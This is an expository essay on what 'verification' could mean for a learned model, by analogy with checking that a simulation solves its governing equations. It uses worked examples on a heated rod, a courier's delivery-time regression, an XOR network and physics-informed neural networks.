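# Training objectives as a counterpart to governing equations: what verifying a learned model could mean

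## What verification checks in a simulation and what training does to a model

In computational science, verification means checking that a computer has solved a set of equations correctly. An engineer who simulates the air around a wing starts from equations of fluid motion that existed before the program. These are the governing equations, the equations (usually differential equations) that the simulation is meant to solve. The mathematical accuracy of the program's output depends on how close it is to their solution.

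To build a machine-learning model, developers collect examples, choose a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that sets those numbers. They don't write down equations that the finished model ought to obey, but they do write down a training objective, which is the quantity the procedure lowers or raises, such as the average error on the examples. That makes the objective the nearest thing a learned model has to governing equations. On this analogy, verifying the model would mean checking that training found the optimum its designers intended. Different authors have argued for different parts of the analogy, and the full version given here is a reconstruction. Whether it holds depends on the details of both simulation verification and model training.

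### From an equation to an output

Take a thin metal rod of length 1 with both ends in ice water and a heater running along it. Once the temperature has settled, and with the units chosen to make the constants disappear, the temperature u(x) at position x obeys

−u″(x) = f(x), with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 0.

Here f(x) is the strength of the heater at x, and u″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the temperature curve bends.

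A computer cannot store a temperature for every one of infinitely many points. The programmer therefore picks grid points a distance h apart and replaces the second derivative with a combination of neighboring values, the central difference:

−(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁) / h² = fᵢ.

With h = 0.1, this gives nine algebraic equations for nine unknown temperatures, and a program solves them. The resulting numbers approximate the solution of the original equation, one hopes closely enough, but they do not solve it exactly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out.

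Things can go wrong at each step of this path, and engineers have separate names for the checks. Code verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended algorithm. Solution verification estimates how far a computed result is from the true solution of the equations. Validation checks that the equations represent the real system well enough for the purpose at hand. (One later sentence of the encyclopedia entry swaps "verification" and "validation", contradicting the entry's own definitions.) *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) defines verification more briefly as solving the chosen equations correctly, and validation as choosing the correct equations.

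A real rod loses some heat through its sides, and the equation above has no term for that. A program could solve the equation to ten digits and still give temperatures that differ from measured ones, in which case the code would pass verification but the model would fail validation. A model is also validated only for a range of conditions. Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004), in *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, give the example of a turbulence model that predicts surface heating to within 10% for the kind of flow used to calibrate it, but perhaps only to within 50% once a shock wave has separated the flow from the surface.

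The order of the two checks also matters. If nobody has verified the code, a mismatch with experiment could come from a bug or from a bad model, and Pronskikh (2019) argues in *Computer Modeling and Simulation* that there is no way to tell which. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that anyone can separate the two checks in very complex simulations.

### A manufactured solution, worked through

The obvious way to test a solver is to give it a problem with a known solution, but the equations engineers care about have few of these, and they tend to be too simple to test the whole code. Roy's example is the flow between two parallel plates, one of them sliding. The fluid's velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other, so its second derivative is zero everywhere, and a bug in the viscous diffusion code could go undetected.

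The method of manufactured solutions turns the problem around. The tester picks the answer first and then works out which problem it answers. For the rod, let the answer be

u(x) = sin(πx).

The chosen temperature, u(x) = sin(πx), is zero at both ends, as the boundary conditions require. Differentiating it twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the heat source that would produce this temperature is f(x) = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program only f and compares the output with sin(πx). The chosen temperature need not be physically realistic, since the test concerns only the mathematics.

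At h = 0.1 the largest error is 0.00827, in the middle of the rod, where the program prints 1.00827 and the true value is 1. At h = 0.05 the largest error is 0.00206.

Are these errors small enough? Their size alone does not settle it, because a subtle bug can also produce small errors. The informative thing is how fast they shrink, and theory fixes that in advance. Expanding u around a grid point in a Taylor series shows what the central difference really computes:

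(u(x−h) − 2u(x) + u(x+h)) / h² = u″(x) + (h²/12)·u⁗(x) + smaller terms.

The leftover is proportional to h². The scheme therefore has a *formal order of accuracy* of two, and halving h should cut the error to a quarter. The *observed order* comes from the two runs:

p = log₂(0.00827 / 0.00206) ≈ 2.

The two orders agree, so the program passes. Roy ranks this test above expert judgment of the output, measuring the size of the error, and checking that the error shrinks at all, because it is the hardest to satisfy and so the most sensitive to mistakes.

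Two deliberate errors show what the test can catch. In the first, the program reads the heater strength one grid point too far to the right. In the second, it averages the heater strengths at the two neighboring points instead of using the strength at the point itself.

| | Correct program | Heater read one point off | Heater averaged over neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, h = 0.1 | 0.00827 | 0.0917 | 0.0411 |
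| Largest error, h = 0.05 | 0.00206 | 0.0397 | 0.0103 |
| Observed order | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The off-by-one program still draws a smooth hump that looks like a temperature curve, and its error shrinks on the finer grid, so someone judging by eye could easily miss the mistake. But its observed order is 1.2 on these grids and falls toward 1 on finer ones, when it should be 2. A lower order than theory predicts means that the program is not carrying out the scheme its author intended, or that the conditions of the test do not hold. Roy's list of other causes includes a defective algorithm, a solution that is not smooth enough, a grid too coarse for the leading error term to dominate, and contamination by other numerical errors. Because the test does not locate the fault, Roy and his colleagues suggest checking where in the domain the error is concentrated, or switching off terms of the manufactured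 solution one at a time.

The averaging mistake goes undetected because its errors, though five times too large, still fall by the expected factor of four. Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, claim that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, which this one does not. *Rigorous Code Verification* proposes also comparing the size of the error on a given grid with the size that theory predicts for that grid. For the rod, the leading term of the predicted error is π²h²/12, or 0.00822 at h = 0.1. The correct program's error of 0.00827 is close to this prediction, while the averaging program's error is 0.0411.

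Roy and his colleagues applied the same procedure to two working fluid-dynamics codes, Premo and Wind, using five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points and manufactured formulas for density, velocity and pressure. Both codes showed second-order accuracy, as they should. The result covers only the options that the test exercised, so any boundary condition or physical model it didn't use remains unverified.

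The method also requires smooth solutions, because the Taylor argument fails at shock waves and sharp material boundaries. Kadowaki (2022) raises a deeper objection in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*. For most equations, the tester has to add an artificial source term to make the chosen answer fit, so the test measures the error on an altered problem, and inferring the error on the original problem takes extra assumptions. (The rod example avoids this because its equation had a source term from the start.) The objection seems weak against using the method to find bugs, since mostly the same lines of code run in both cases, but it is a good objection to treating a passed test as a guarantee of accuracy on the problems the code was written for, which need their own error estimate.

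### Estimating the error when nobody knows the solution

Solution verification deals with the runs that people want results from, where there is no known answer to compare against. Its main tool is grid refinement, which involves running the same problem on successively finer grids and tracking how the output changes. Richardson extrapolation then estimates the error from these changes.

Suppose the quantity of interest has an unknown true value A, and the program gives A₁ on a grid of spacing h and A₂ on a coarser grid of spacing 2h. If the scheme is second order, then to a good approximation

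A₁ = A + g·h² and A₂ = A + 4g·h²,

where g is an unknown constant. Two equations are enough to eliminate g:

A ≈ A₁ + (A₁ − A₂)/3.

For a scheme of order p and grids whose spacings differ by a factor r, the 3 becomes rᵖ − 1. At the middle of the rod, where A₁ = 1.00206 and A₂ = 1.00827, the formula gives 0.99999, and the true value is 1. Lewis Fry Richardson, after whom the method is named, used it to find the stresses in a masonry dam from two solutions he had calculated by hand.

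Reporting the difference between the two grids as the error, without applying the formula, can be very misleading. Roy shows that a 5% difference between grids corresponds to an error of about 0.71% for a third-order scheme with r = 2, and to about 9.1% for a first-order scheme with r = 1.5.

The extrapolation depends on p being right, and a third grid allows a check. With spacings h, 2h and 4h and results A₁, A₂ and A₃,

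p = log₂((A₃ − A₂)/(A₂ − A₁)).

For the rod, adding a run at h = 0.025 again gives an observed order of about 2. When the observed order matches the formal one, we have some reason to trust the estimate, though the true value may still lie on either side of it. Patrick Roache, who helped originate the manufactured-solution method, therefore recommends multiplying the estimated error by a safety factor of 1.25 if three grids confirm the order, or 3 if there are only two grids. Roy warns that no safety factor is sure to be large enough if the grids are much too coarse.

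Computers also introduce numerical error by rounding their arithmetic, and programs that solve equations by repeatedly improving an estimate add more because they usually stop before reaching the exact solution. Roy's rule of thumb for measuring the order of accuracy is to keep both errors at least 100 times smaller than the discretization error.

### Why there has to be exactly one solution

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a "true solution". Mathematicians call a problem *well-posed* if it has a solution, if it has only one, and if that solution changes continuously with the data, so that a slight change in the heater or the end temperatures changes the answer only slightly. The rod problem meets all three conditions. Recovering an earlier temperature from the present one fails the continuity condition, because tiny errors in today's measurements can produce enormous differences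 in the reconstructed past.

Uniqueness is the condition that matters most here. Without the boundary conditions, the equation −u″ = π² sin(πx) has the solution sin(πx) + a + bx for any numbers a and b, because adding a straight line does not change how a curve bends. The discretization error is the computed value minus the exact value, so it is not defined when there are infinitely many exact solutions. A program might still print an answer, and might print nearly the same one on every grid, but that answer would depend on accidental details of its algorithm as well as on the equation. A tester could confirm that the output satisfies the equation, but not that it is the temperature of the rod. Restoring u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 0 forces a and b to zero, which leaves sin(πx) as the only solution to compare the output with.

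The standard theory makes the same assumption. Lax's equivalence theorem, which Roy cites as the basis for expecting convergence, gives the conditions under which a numerical scheme's output approaches the exact solution as the grid gets finer. The discretized equations must approach the original ones, and errors must not grow as the computation proceeds. The theorem applies only to linear problems that are "properly-posed".

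### What training does to a model

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) use the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as the running example in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*. A traditional modeler starts with physical equations for the flow of ice, discretizes them and solves them. A machine-learning modeler starts with data, in this case ice thickness and friction paired with ice speed, and adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the recorded speeds. Those speeds came from a traditional simulation, which is common when the purpose is to get a faster substitute for it. They describe the traditional approach as deductive and the learned one as inductive, and propose adapted versions of code and solution verification for learned models.

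The vocabulary of training is easiest to pick up from a model small enough to do by hand. A courier wants to predict how long a delivery will take. She has records of three trips: 1 km took 5 minutes, 2 km took 9 and 3 km took 11. Her model is

predicted minutes = w × kilometers.

The number w is the model's *parameter*, the part that training can change. A neural network is also a formula with parameters, but it may have billions of them.

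A *loss* measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is the squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and what happened. Averaging it over the n recorded trips, with distances xᵢ and times yᵢ, gives the *empirical loss*:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

With w = 0, the model predicts that every trip takes zero minutes, and L is 75.7. With w = 4, the predictions are 4, 8 and 12 minutes, each off by one minute, and L is 1. No other value of w gives a lower loss, so w = 4 is called the *minimizer*. The lowest loss is above zero because no straight line through the origin passes through all three records.

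The designer chooses the loss. Squared error penalizes a prediction that is two minutes too short as much as one that is two minutes too long, but a courier who loses customers by arriving late might want a larger penalty for predictions that are too short. Jakeman and colleagues recommend choosing a loss that suits the model's use, such as an asymmetric loss where large events matter most.

*Gradient descent* is the standard way to bring the loss down. The procedure computes the slope of the loss at the current value of w and moves w a little way downhill:

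new w = w − η · L′(w), where L′(w) = (2/n) · Σ xᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ).

The step size η (eta) is a small number the designer picks. If training starts at w = 0 with η = 0.05, the slope is −37.3, so the first step takes w to 1.87 and the loss to 22.2. The second takes w to 2.86 and the loss to 7.0. After ten steps, w is 3.99 and the loss is within a thousandth of its minimum. If training stopped after two steps, its *optimization error* would be the gap between the loss of 7.0 and the minimum of 1.

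This model is simple enough that one line of algebra gives w = 4 without gradient descent. Large networks have no such formula. Their loss also has more than one low point, and gradient descent can stall far from the lowest. Training normally estimates the slope from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, so two runs that differ only in their random numbers can end with different parameters, as Jakeman and colleagues note.

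The courier does not really care about those three trips. She cares about trips she has yet to make. Suppose that her deliveries come from some stable pattern of distances, traffic and weather, which produces certain trips often and others rarely. If the three records came from that pattern, it is the *training distribution*, written D. The *expected loss* is the average over everything D could produce, with each kind of trip counted in proportion to its probability:

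R(w) = E[(w·x − y)²], for trips (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute R exactly, because nobody has all the trips, so training minimizes L instead. To see how well that has worked, developers set aside some examples, called the *test set*, and never train on them. Suppose the courier had set aside two more records, 1.5 km in 8 minutes and 2.5 km in 10. The model with w = 4 predicts 6 and 10 minutes, so its test loss is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, twice its loss on the training trips. This is a rough estimate of R because it uses only two trips. Thousands of trips would give a good one.

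It would still be an estimate for trips from D. If D contains only rides across town, the test set provides almost no evidence of the model's accuracy on a 60 km ride into the hills, for which it predicts exactly four hours. Such a ride is *off-distribution*, meaning that D never or almost never produces it. The word "validating" can mislead here, because machine-learning practitioners often use it for testing a model on held-out data, as in cross-validation. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish this, which estimates accuracy on data like the training data, from validation in the engineer's sense, which assesses whether the model is acceptable for its intended use.

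Some training has no recorded right answers. In *reinforcement learning* a program takes actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what happened. Imagine software that chooses the courier's route street by street and earns 1 point for each parcel that arrives on time. With θ (theta) standing for all the parameters, the objective is now to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

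J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards over one working day. Training runs the software many times, estimates from the results which changes to θ would raise J, and steps uphill instead of down. One complication has no parallel in the three recorded trips. The situations that the software meets depend on the routes it has already chosen, so the training distribution shifts as the parameters do, and a street that the software stops using early on may hardly appear in its later training at all.

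## How a training objective can stand in for governing equations

Solving an equation and lowering a loss look like different jobs, but for the rod and the courier they come to the same thing. Put a single grid point in the middle of the rod, so that h = 0.5. Both ends are at zero and f = π² in the middle, so the discretized equation shrinks to

8u = π².

The u that solves this equation also makes

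I(u) = 4u² − π²u

as small as possible, because the slope of I is 8u − π², and the slope is zero at the lowest point. The courier's loss over her three trips multiplies out to

L(w) = (14w² − 112w + 227)/3,

and its slope is zero where 14w = 56. One parabola has its lowest point at u ≈ 1.23 (a poor answer, since the true value is 1, but the grid could hardly be coarser) and the other at w = 4.

*Machine Learning and Computational Mathematics* (E, 2020) treats solving the linear equations that come from discretizing a standard class of differential equations as minimizing a single quadratic function. A minimization problem can also be turned into an equation. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network Architecture with a Continuous Symmetry* (2023) describes training as a problem in the calculus of variations, which looks for a best function rather than a best number. The optimal parameters for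 such a problem must satisfy an exact equation that can be derived from it, called the Euler-Lagrange equation.

Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, describes many learning methods as starting with a continuous problem, replacing it with an approximation a computer can evaluate, and then minimizing that approximation over all the functions a given network can represent. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint*, had already recovered two-layer networks and residual networks, up to a rescaling, as particular discretizations of continuous problems.

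### The correspondence item by item

| In a simulation | The rod | In a learned model | The courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | −u″ = f, with both ends at zero | Training objective | Expected squared error, R |
| Data of the problem | Heater strength and end temperatures | Training distribution | Her usual pattern of trips |
| Discretized equations | Nine equations at h = 0.1 | Loss on a finite sample | L, over three trips |
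| Form of the approximate solution | Values at grid points | Architecture | w × kilometers |
| Numerical solver | Program that solves the nine equations | Optimizer | Gradient descent |
| Exact solution | sin(πx) | Minimizer | The w with the lowest R |
| Discretization error | 0.00827 at h = 0.1 | Sampling error | w is 4 from three trips, 4.13 from all five |
| Error from stopping the solver early | Practically none | Optimization error | Loss of 7.0 after two steps, when 1 is possible |
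| Validation | Do measured temperatures agree? | Does the objective capture the purpose? | Does squared error suit someone who loses customers by being late? |

The middle of the table, from the discretized equations to the optimizer, follows Makridakis. The two types of error on the learned side are from Jakeman and colleagues, who define sampling error as the result of training on finite and possibly noisy data. The last row extends their advice to choose a loss that suits the model's use.

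The error rows match only roughly. Part of a discretization error comes from the limited form of the approximate solution, and the learned counterpart is the limit of the architecture. For example, no choice of w lets a straight line fit a curve. The programmer can also look up the heater strength f at any point of the rod, whereas the courier knows her training distribution only through the trips she has recorded.

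### Data, architecture and weights as rival candidates

Verification needs a precise statement, made in advance, that one can compare the result with. The statement need not be an equation, so a training objective could serve. Some simulations also do without differential equations. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example, colored squares on a chessboard each follow a preference about their neighbors, and no overall equation governs the board. A programmer can still check the code against those preferences, because Schelling stated them. Systems engineers use a broader definition, and in *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026), verification means compliance with specifications, which need not be equations.

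A training objective meets that description. Developers write it down before the model exists. It is mathematically exact. Even the expected loss R, which nobody can compute, has a definite value for every w, just as many equations have exact solutions that nobody can write down. Anyone with a finished model and some examples can use the objective to score the model on those examples.

There is also a serious case for treating the training data as the counterpart to governing equations. Jakeman and colleagues do so in their definition of validation, where one assesses the governing equations of a simulation but the data of a learned model. This is reasonable, since a learned model gets nearly everything it contains about glaciers or deliveries from its examples, and new examples can change it as much as new equations change a simulation.

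But data do not determine which loss to use. Suppose the courier has recorded three trips of 2 km, which took 8, 8 and 14 minutes, and wants a single prediction for that distance. Squared error is lowest at 10 minutes, the mean. Absolute error is lowest at 8, the median. If each minute of underprediction counts three times as much as a minute of overprediction, the best prediction is 14. She could not choose among these three losses by collecting more records of the same kind. The data seem to belong inside the objective, much as the heater strength belongs inside the rod equation. Jakeman and colleagues want validation to cover whether the data adequately represent the conditions of use, and that question is still worth asking when the data are treated as part of the objective.

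An architecture can look remarkably like an equation. Each layer of a residual network adds a correction to the output of the layer before it,

sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + b(sₖ),

and a program that follows a physical system through time does the same at each time step. E draws this parallel for control problems, with the equation of the controlled system in the role of the residual network and random noise in the role of the data. Before training, though, the architecture is an equation with its coefficients missing. "Minutes = w × kilometers" is as compatible with w = 400 as with w = 4. That is why Makridakis treats the architecture as an approximation space, a stock of functions to choose from, which makes it the counterpart of the grid.

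There is one differential equation that training quite literally solves. Gradient descent, as Makridakis points out, is the simplest numerical scheme (the explicit Euler method) for *gradient flow*, in which the parameters slide downhill continuously:

dw/dt = −L′(w).

For the courier, starting from zero, the exact solution is w(t) = 4 − 4e^(−28t/3). At t = 0.05 it has reached 1.49, while the first step of gradient descent lands on 1.87. An engineer would not accept a 25% error in a simulated temperature. The courier has no reason to care, because both routes lead to w = 4 and her predictions depend only on where training ends. Gradient flow governs the parameters during training, and accuracy in following it is not what anyone wants from the finished model. (In a large network the route can affect which minimum training reaches, so the flow is not irrelevant there.)

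The remaining candidate is the trained weights, read as a program. For a tiny network this is easy. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, introduce neural networks with the "exclusive or" function, whose value is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. These weights do the job:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

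Here h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is above zero only if both inputs are 1, and in that case the last line subtracts the count. Nobody can read a big network this way. Boge and Grünke discuss networks for sorting particle collisions that have five hidden layers of 300 units each, with on the order of a trillion paths between the hidden layers. They find it hardly conceivable that a simple algorithm could let a person follow the information through such a network. Simulation code at the ATLAS experiment at CERN is also enormous, but physicists wrote it from physics models, and some 250,000 lines of it come with about 70,000 lines of commentary.

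Even if better tools one day make a network's weights readable, the weights could not serve as the equations, because they are what we are testing. A check of the network against its own weights could never fail. Similarly, we can call the three-line program above correct only because someone had already defined "exclusive or".

### Describing a system and scoring a description

So the objective is the best candidate, but unlike a governing equation, it doesn't describe the system being modeled. The rod equation relates the temperature to the heater, and an engineer can test whether real rods behave that way. The courier's loss scores a set of predictions and has no terms for traffic or hills. The choice between 8, 10 and 14 minutes depended on her customers rather than the roads.

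Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, begins the history of the term with astronomers who measured the same position repeatedly and got different results. They understood error as the distance between a known measurement and an unknown true value, which they could estimate by combining many measurements. The statistician Abraham Wald used the term "loss" in 1939 with industrial production in mind, where one can often express the cost of a mistake in money. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early theory of neural networks around a device called the perceptron, then redefined error as the difference between the response obtained and the response desired, which is known because someone has supplied it. Vladimir Vapnik later used loss functions to distinguish learning tasks: a loss of 0 or 1 for recognizing patterns, squared error for predicting quantities, and a logarithmic loss for estimating probabilities.

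Campolo describes Rosenblatt's step as a subtle move from uncertainty to normativity, from what is the case to what the output ought to be. This contrast is weaker for the courier, whose "desired" answers are just the times her trips took. It fits the route-planning software much better, because somebody had to decide that a punctual parcel was worth 1 point, a value that nothing about the streets determined.

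In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, the philosophers of science Buijsman and Durán (2024) observe that many learned models do not represent their target by a set of equations and have no explicit representations of physical quantities. One of their examples is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the folded shapes of proteins. Real folding depends on energy minima, but Perrakis and Sixma, two scientists they quote, hold that AlphaFold learned the results of folding without any access to those minima.

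Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, accepts the contrast between models whose equations refer to processes in the target and models that essentially minimize a loss, but argues that the second kind can still represent something. Schelling's chessboard resembles no real city, yet with the right interpretation it supports the true claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even a weak preference about their neighbors' race. Similarly, a network that classifies photographs of moles might support claims about which features can indicate melanoma. This is a plausible defense of learned models, but it gives less support to the idea that the objective can stand in for governing equations, because the interpretation is added after training and relies on evidence from outside the model. The rod equation, by contrast, was already about heat before anyone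 ran a program.

Governing equations are also less purely descriptive than they can seem. Winsberg points out that modelers often choose equations as a compromise between what describes the phenomenon best and what a computer can handle, and sometimes choose them to cancel out discretization errors. An equation for the atmosphere adjusted in these ways still represents the atmosphere, though, so one can compare it with the weather. A loss allows a similar comparison only if it is built from a physical equation, as in physics-informed networks. Any other loss has to be compared with the purpose it is meant to serve. Campolo mentions how easily people move from an objective such as predicting the next word to the claim that a model understands language, but a low loss does not by itself justify that claim.

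### Two readings of "the intended optimum"

If an equation has exactly one solution, "the program found the solution" can mean only one thing. But "training found the intended optimum" can mean either that training found some minimizer, a model whose loss is as low as it can go, or that it found the particular minimizer its designers had in mind.

The little network shows how far apart these can be. Suppose its designers want "exclusive or" but the training examples happen to leave out the case where both inputs are 1. In the other three cases h₂ is zero, so the coefficient −2 in the last line has no effect on the loss. Change it to −1 and the network computes ordinary "or", which gives 1 when both inputs are 1. Both networks have a loss of exactly zero, and nothing in the objective favors the one the designers wanted. (Large networks usually have very many such alternatives.)

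A version of this ambiguity appears in the philosophy of simulation. Claus Beisbart holds that we may believe a simulation's results if we have good reason to believe that the program works as intended. Buijsman and Durán consider the same standard for learned models and ask which intentions are relevant. If the intention is only that the model should predict accurately on a test set, it is easy to verify, but they consider it too limited to justify believing the model's results in general.

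Makridakis makes the same point mathematically: a model can reach a small training loss and look reasonable while being far from the intended solution. Similarly, some equations of fluid flow have several solutions in a weakened sense, and mathematicians add a requirement, called an entropy condition, to single out the physically relevant one. For certain learning problems, Makridakis needs no such condition because the loss is *stable*, meaning roughly that a model with a consistently small loss must be close to the true solution. Where such a proof is available, the two readings nearly coincide. However, the proof requires a true solution, and the loss on three rows of "exclusive or" does not define one.

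To trust a model, people need the second reading to be true, that training found the model the designers meant. They rely on the model's outputs in the situations where they use it. Someone who feeds two ones into the network needs a 0, and zero training loss gives them no reason to expect a 0 rather than a 1. Training doesn't have to reach the exact minimum. A network that gave 0.01 and 0.99 where it should give 0 and 1, in all four cases, would have a slightly higher loss than the "or" network on the three training examples, but it would be the better one to use.

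## Physics-informed networks, where the loss is the equation

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a position as input (and a time, if the problem involves one) and returns a quantity such as the temperature or velocity there. Its training objective penalizes it for violating a governing differential equation written down in advance, so asking whether training found the intended optimum amounts to asking whether the network solved the equation. Mishra and Molinaro (2020), in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, trace the method to older work that George Karniadakis and his collaborators revived and named.

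### The rod as a training problem

A PINN for the rod is a network u_θ(x), where θ again stands for all the parameters. Its *residual* is the amount by which it violates the rod equation at x:

R(x) = −u_θ″(x) − f(x).

The loss is the mean squared residual at N sampled positions, which practitioners call collocation points, plus a penalty for missing the ice-water temperature at the ends:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ R(xᵢ)² + λ · [u_θ(0)² + u_θ(1)²].

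The designer picks λ, which sets how much the ends count. If the temperature also changed with time, the loss would need another term for the squared difference between the network's output and the starting temperatures. Training then goes as follows:

1. Choose the collocation points, on a grid or at random.
2. Give the network random weights.
3. At every collocation point, compute the network's output and its derivatives with respect to x. Automatic differentiation does this by applying the chain rule to the network's own formula, so there is no grid spacing h and no central difference.
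4. Compute the loss and take one step of gradient descent.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the loss stops falling.

Suppose that partway through training the network's curve is 3x(1 − x). Then −u_θ″ is 6 everywhere. The heater strength is 9.87 in the middle of the rod and 3.05 at x = 0.1, so the residual is −3.87 in the middle and 2.95 at x = 0.1. The curve bends too little in the middle and too much near the end, and the next steps of training should correct both.

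PINNs use smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent because the max(0, ·) units of the "exclusive or" network would not work. Those units produce curves made of straight pieces, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so changing the weights would not change the residual.

None of these steps uses a known temperature inside the rod, so Mishra and Molinaro describe such a PINN as purely a numerical method for the equation. Developers who have measurements can add the squared error on them to the loss. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, call this hybrid modeling and note that its physics may be incomplete or slightly wrong, in which case even the true temperatures would leave some residual.

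### From a small residual to a small error

Training lowers the residual, but users care about the error, e(x) = u_θ(x) − u(x). For the rod, the two have a simple relation. The true temperature satisfies −u″ = f and the network satisfies −u_θ″ = f + R, so subtracting one from the other gives

−e″(x) = R(x), with e(0) = u_θ(0) and e(1) = u_θ(1).

This is the rod equation again, with the residual as the heater. A uniform heater of strength M, with both ends in ice water, produces the temperature Mx(1 − x)/2, which is at most M/8. A heater that is nowhere stronger than M cannot make the rod any hotter. So

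largest error ≤ M/8 + m,

where M is the largest size of the residual anywhere on the rod and m is the larger of the two misses at the ends. For the curve 3x(1 − x), M is 6 and m is 0, so the error is at most 0.75. The actual largest error is 0.25.

An inequality of this type is a *stability estimate*. Mishra and Molinaro assume one for a general equation D(u) = f:

‖u − v‖ ≤ C_pde · ‖D(u) − D(v)‖.

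The double bars measure the size of a function over the whole domain. In words, two functions that nearly satisfy the same equation must be close to each other, and C_pde limits how far apart they can be. The equation here includes its boundary conditions. Without them, the rod equation has infinitely many solutions, all with zero residual, so no constant C_pde could exist.

The estimate needs the residual over the whole domain, whereas training computes it only at N points. Mishra and Molinaro therefore add a term for what might happen between the points:

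‖u_θ − u‖ ≤ C_pde · E_T + C_pde · C_quad^(1/p) · N^(−α/p).

E_T is the training error, the p-th root of the loss. With p = 2, it is essentially the root-mean-square residual at the collocation points. The last term bounds the error from using those points to estimate the residual over the whole domain. It shrinks as N grows, at a rate α that depends on how the points were chosen, and C_quad is larger when the residual varies more sharply. So the network is close to the true solution if the equation is stable, training has made the residual small at the sampled points, and the residual varies smoothly enough between them.

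The proof uses no facts about neural networks or training, and Mishra and Molinaro note that the bound holds for any function. The bound is therefore a form of solution verification that works on a single finished network. Grid refinement is harder to apply to neural networks. Jakeman and colleagues observe that most networks have no known convergence rate to compare with and no general procedure for refinement as the data increase, which complicates Richardson extrapolation.

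However, only E_T is easy to compute. For nonlinear equations, C_pde depends on the smoothness of both the network and the unknown solution. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (2024) divides the theory into four questions: whether a network of a given size can make the loss small, whether a small loss implies a small error, how well the sampled loss represents the loss over the whole domain, and whether training can reach a low loss in practice. PINNs have had problems with the last three.

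### A wrong curve with zero loss

Let the collocation points for the rod be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and consider the curve

v(x) = sin(πx) + 4x(1 − x) + (1 − cos 20πx)/(50π²).

The candidate solution is zero at both ends of the rod, and its residual, 16 sin²(10πx), is zero at all eleven collocation points, so its loss is exactly zero. But it gives a temperature of 2 in the middle of the rod, where the true value is 1. Between the collocation points, the residual rises to 16, which is more than the heater's maximum strength.

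Adding points does not remove the problem. With 101 evenly spaced points, a curve with a faster ripple (200π in place of 20π, and 5000π² in place of 50π²) again has zero loss and is still wrong by 1 in the middle. The points are ten times closer together, but the residual between them is ten times steeper, so C_quad in the bound has grown along with N.

Doumèche and colleagues prove the general result that a sequence of networks can drive the sampled loss toward zero while the loss over the whole domain becomes infinite, because the networks' derivatives grow without bound between the sampled points. They criticize earlier error bounds on these grounds. The bound of Mishra and Molinaro depends on a measure of the network's roughness and need not tend to zero as N grows, and one by De Ryck and Mishra assumes that the weights stay bounded. Gradient descent may well find smoother networks, but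 a low sampled loss does not rule out the badly behaved ones.

To counter violent ripples, which require large weights, Doumèche and colleagues add a *ridge* penalty to the loss, a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the number of points grows, the loss over the whole domain approaches its lowest possible value, but this doesn't guarantee that the network itself approaches the solution. For linear equations, they guarantee that too by also penalizing large derivatives.

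### Training that stalls

A PINN can also fail because the optimizer never gets near a low loss. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, demonstrated this with the convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at constant speed β:

∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0, with u(x, 0) = sin(x).

They made x periodic, so a wave that leaves at one end comes back at the other. The equation is very easy to solve, and its exact solution is sin(x − βt), the starting wave shifted to the right. They trained networks with four layers of 50 units, tried a wide range of step sizes, and averaged the errors over at least ten random starts. The networks did well for small β, but for β above 10 the relative error was almost 100%, about the same as for a network that outputs zero everywhere. On an equation that combines a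 chemical reaction with diffusion, the error was 50% for one diffusion coefficient and 93% for a larger one.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues showed that the same architecture could represent the right answer if it was trained differently. Starting with a small β and raising it gradually, or having the network learn a short stretch of time before moving on to the next, cut the error by a factor of 10 to 100. They attribute the original failure to the derivatives in the loss, which made its surface rougher and harder to descend as β grew. Giving the equation less weight made the surface smoother, but then the solutions no longer obeyed the equation.

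*Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) reports a similar test with β = 30 and the starting wave 1 + sin(x). The ordinary PINN had a relative error of 0.57, about the same as predicting 1 everywhere. A new design, intended for families of equations with different coefficients, reduced the error to 0.09. That is much better, but an engineer with a conventional solver would not accept a 9% error on a problem with such a simple exact solution.

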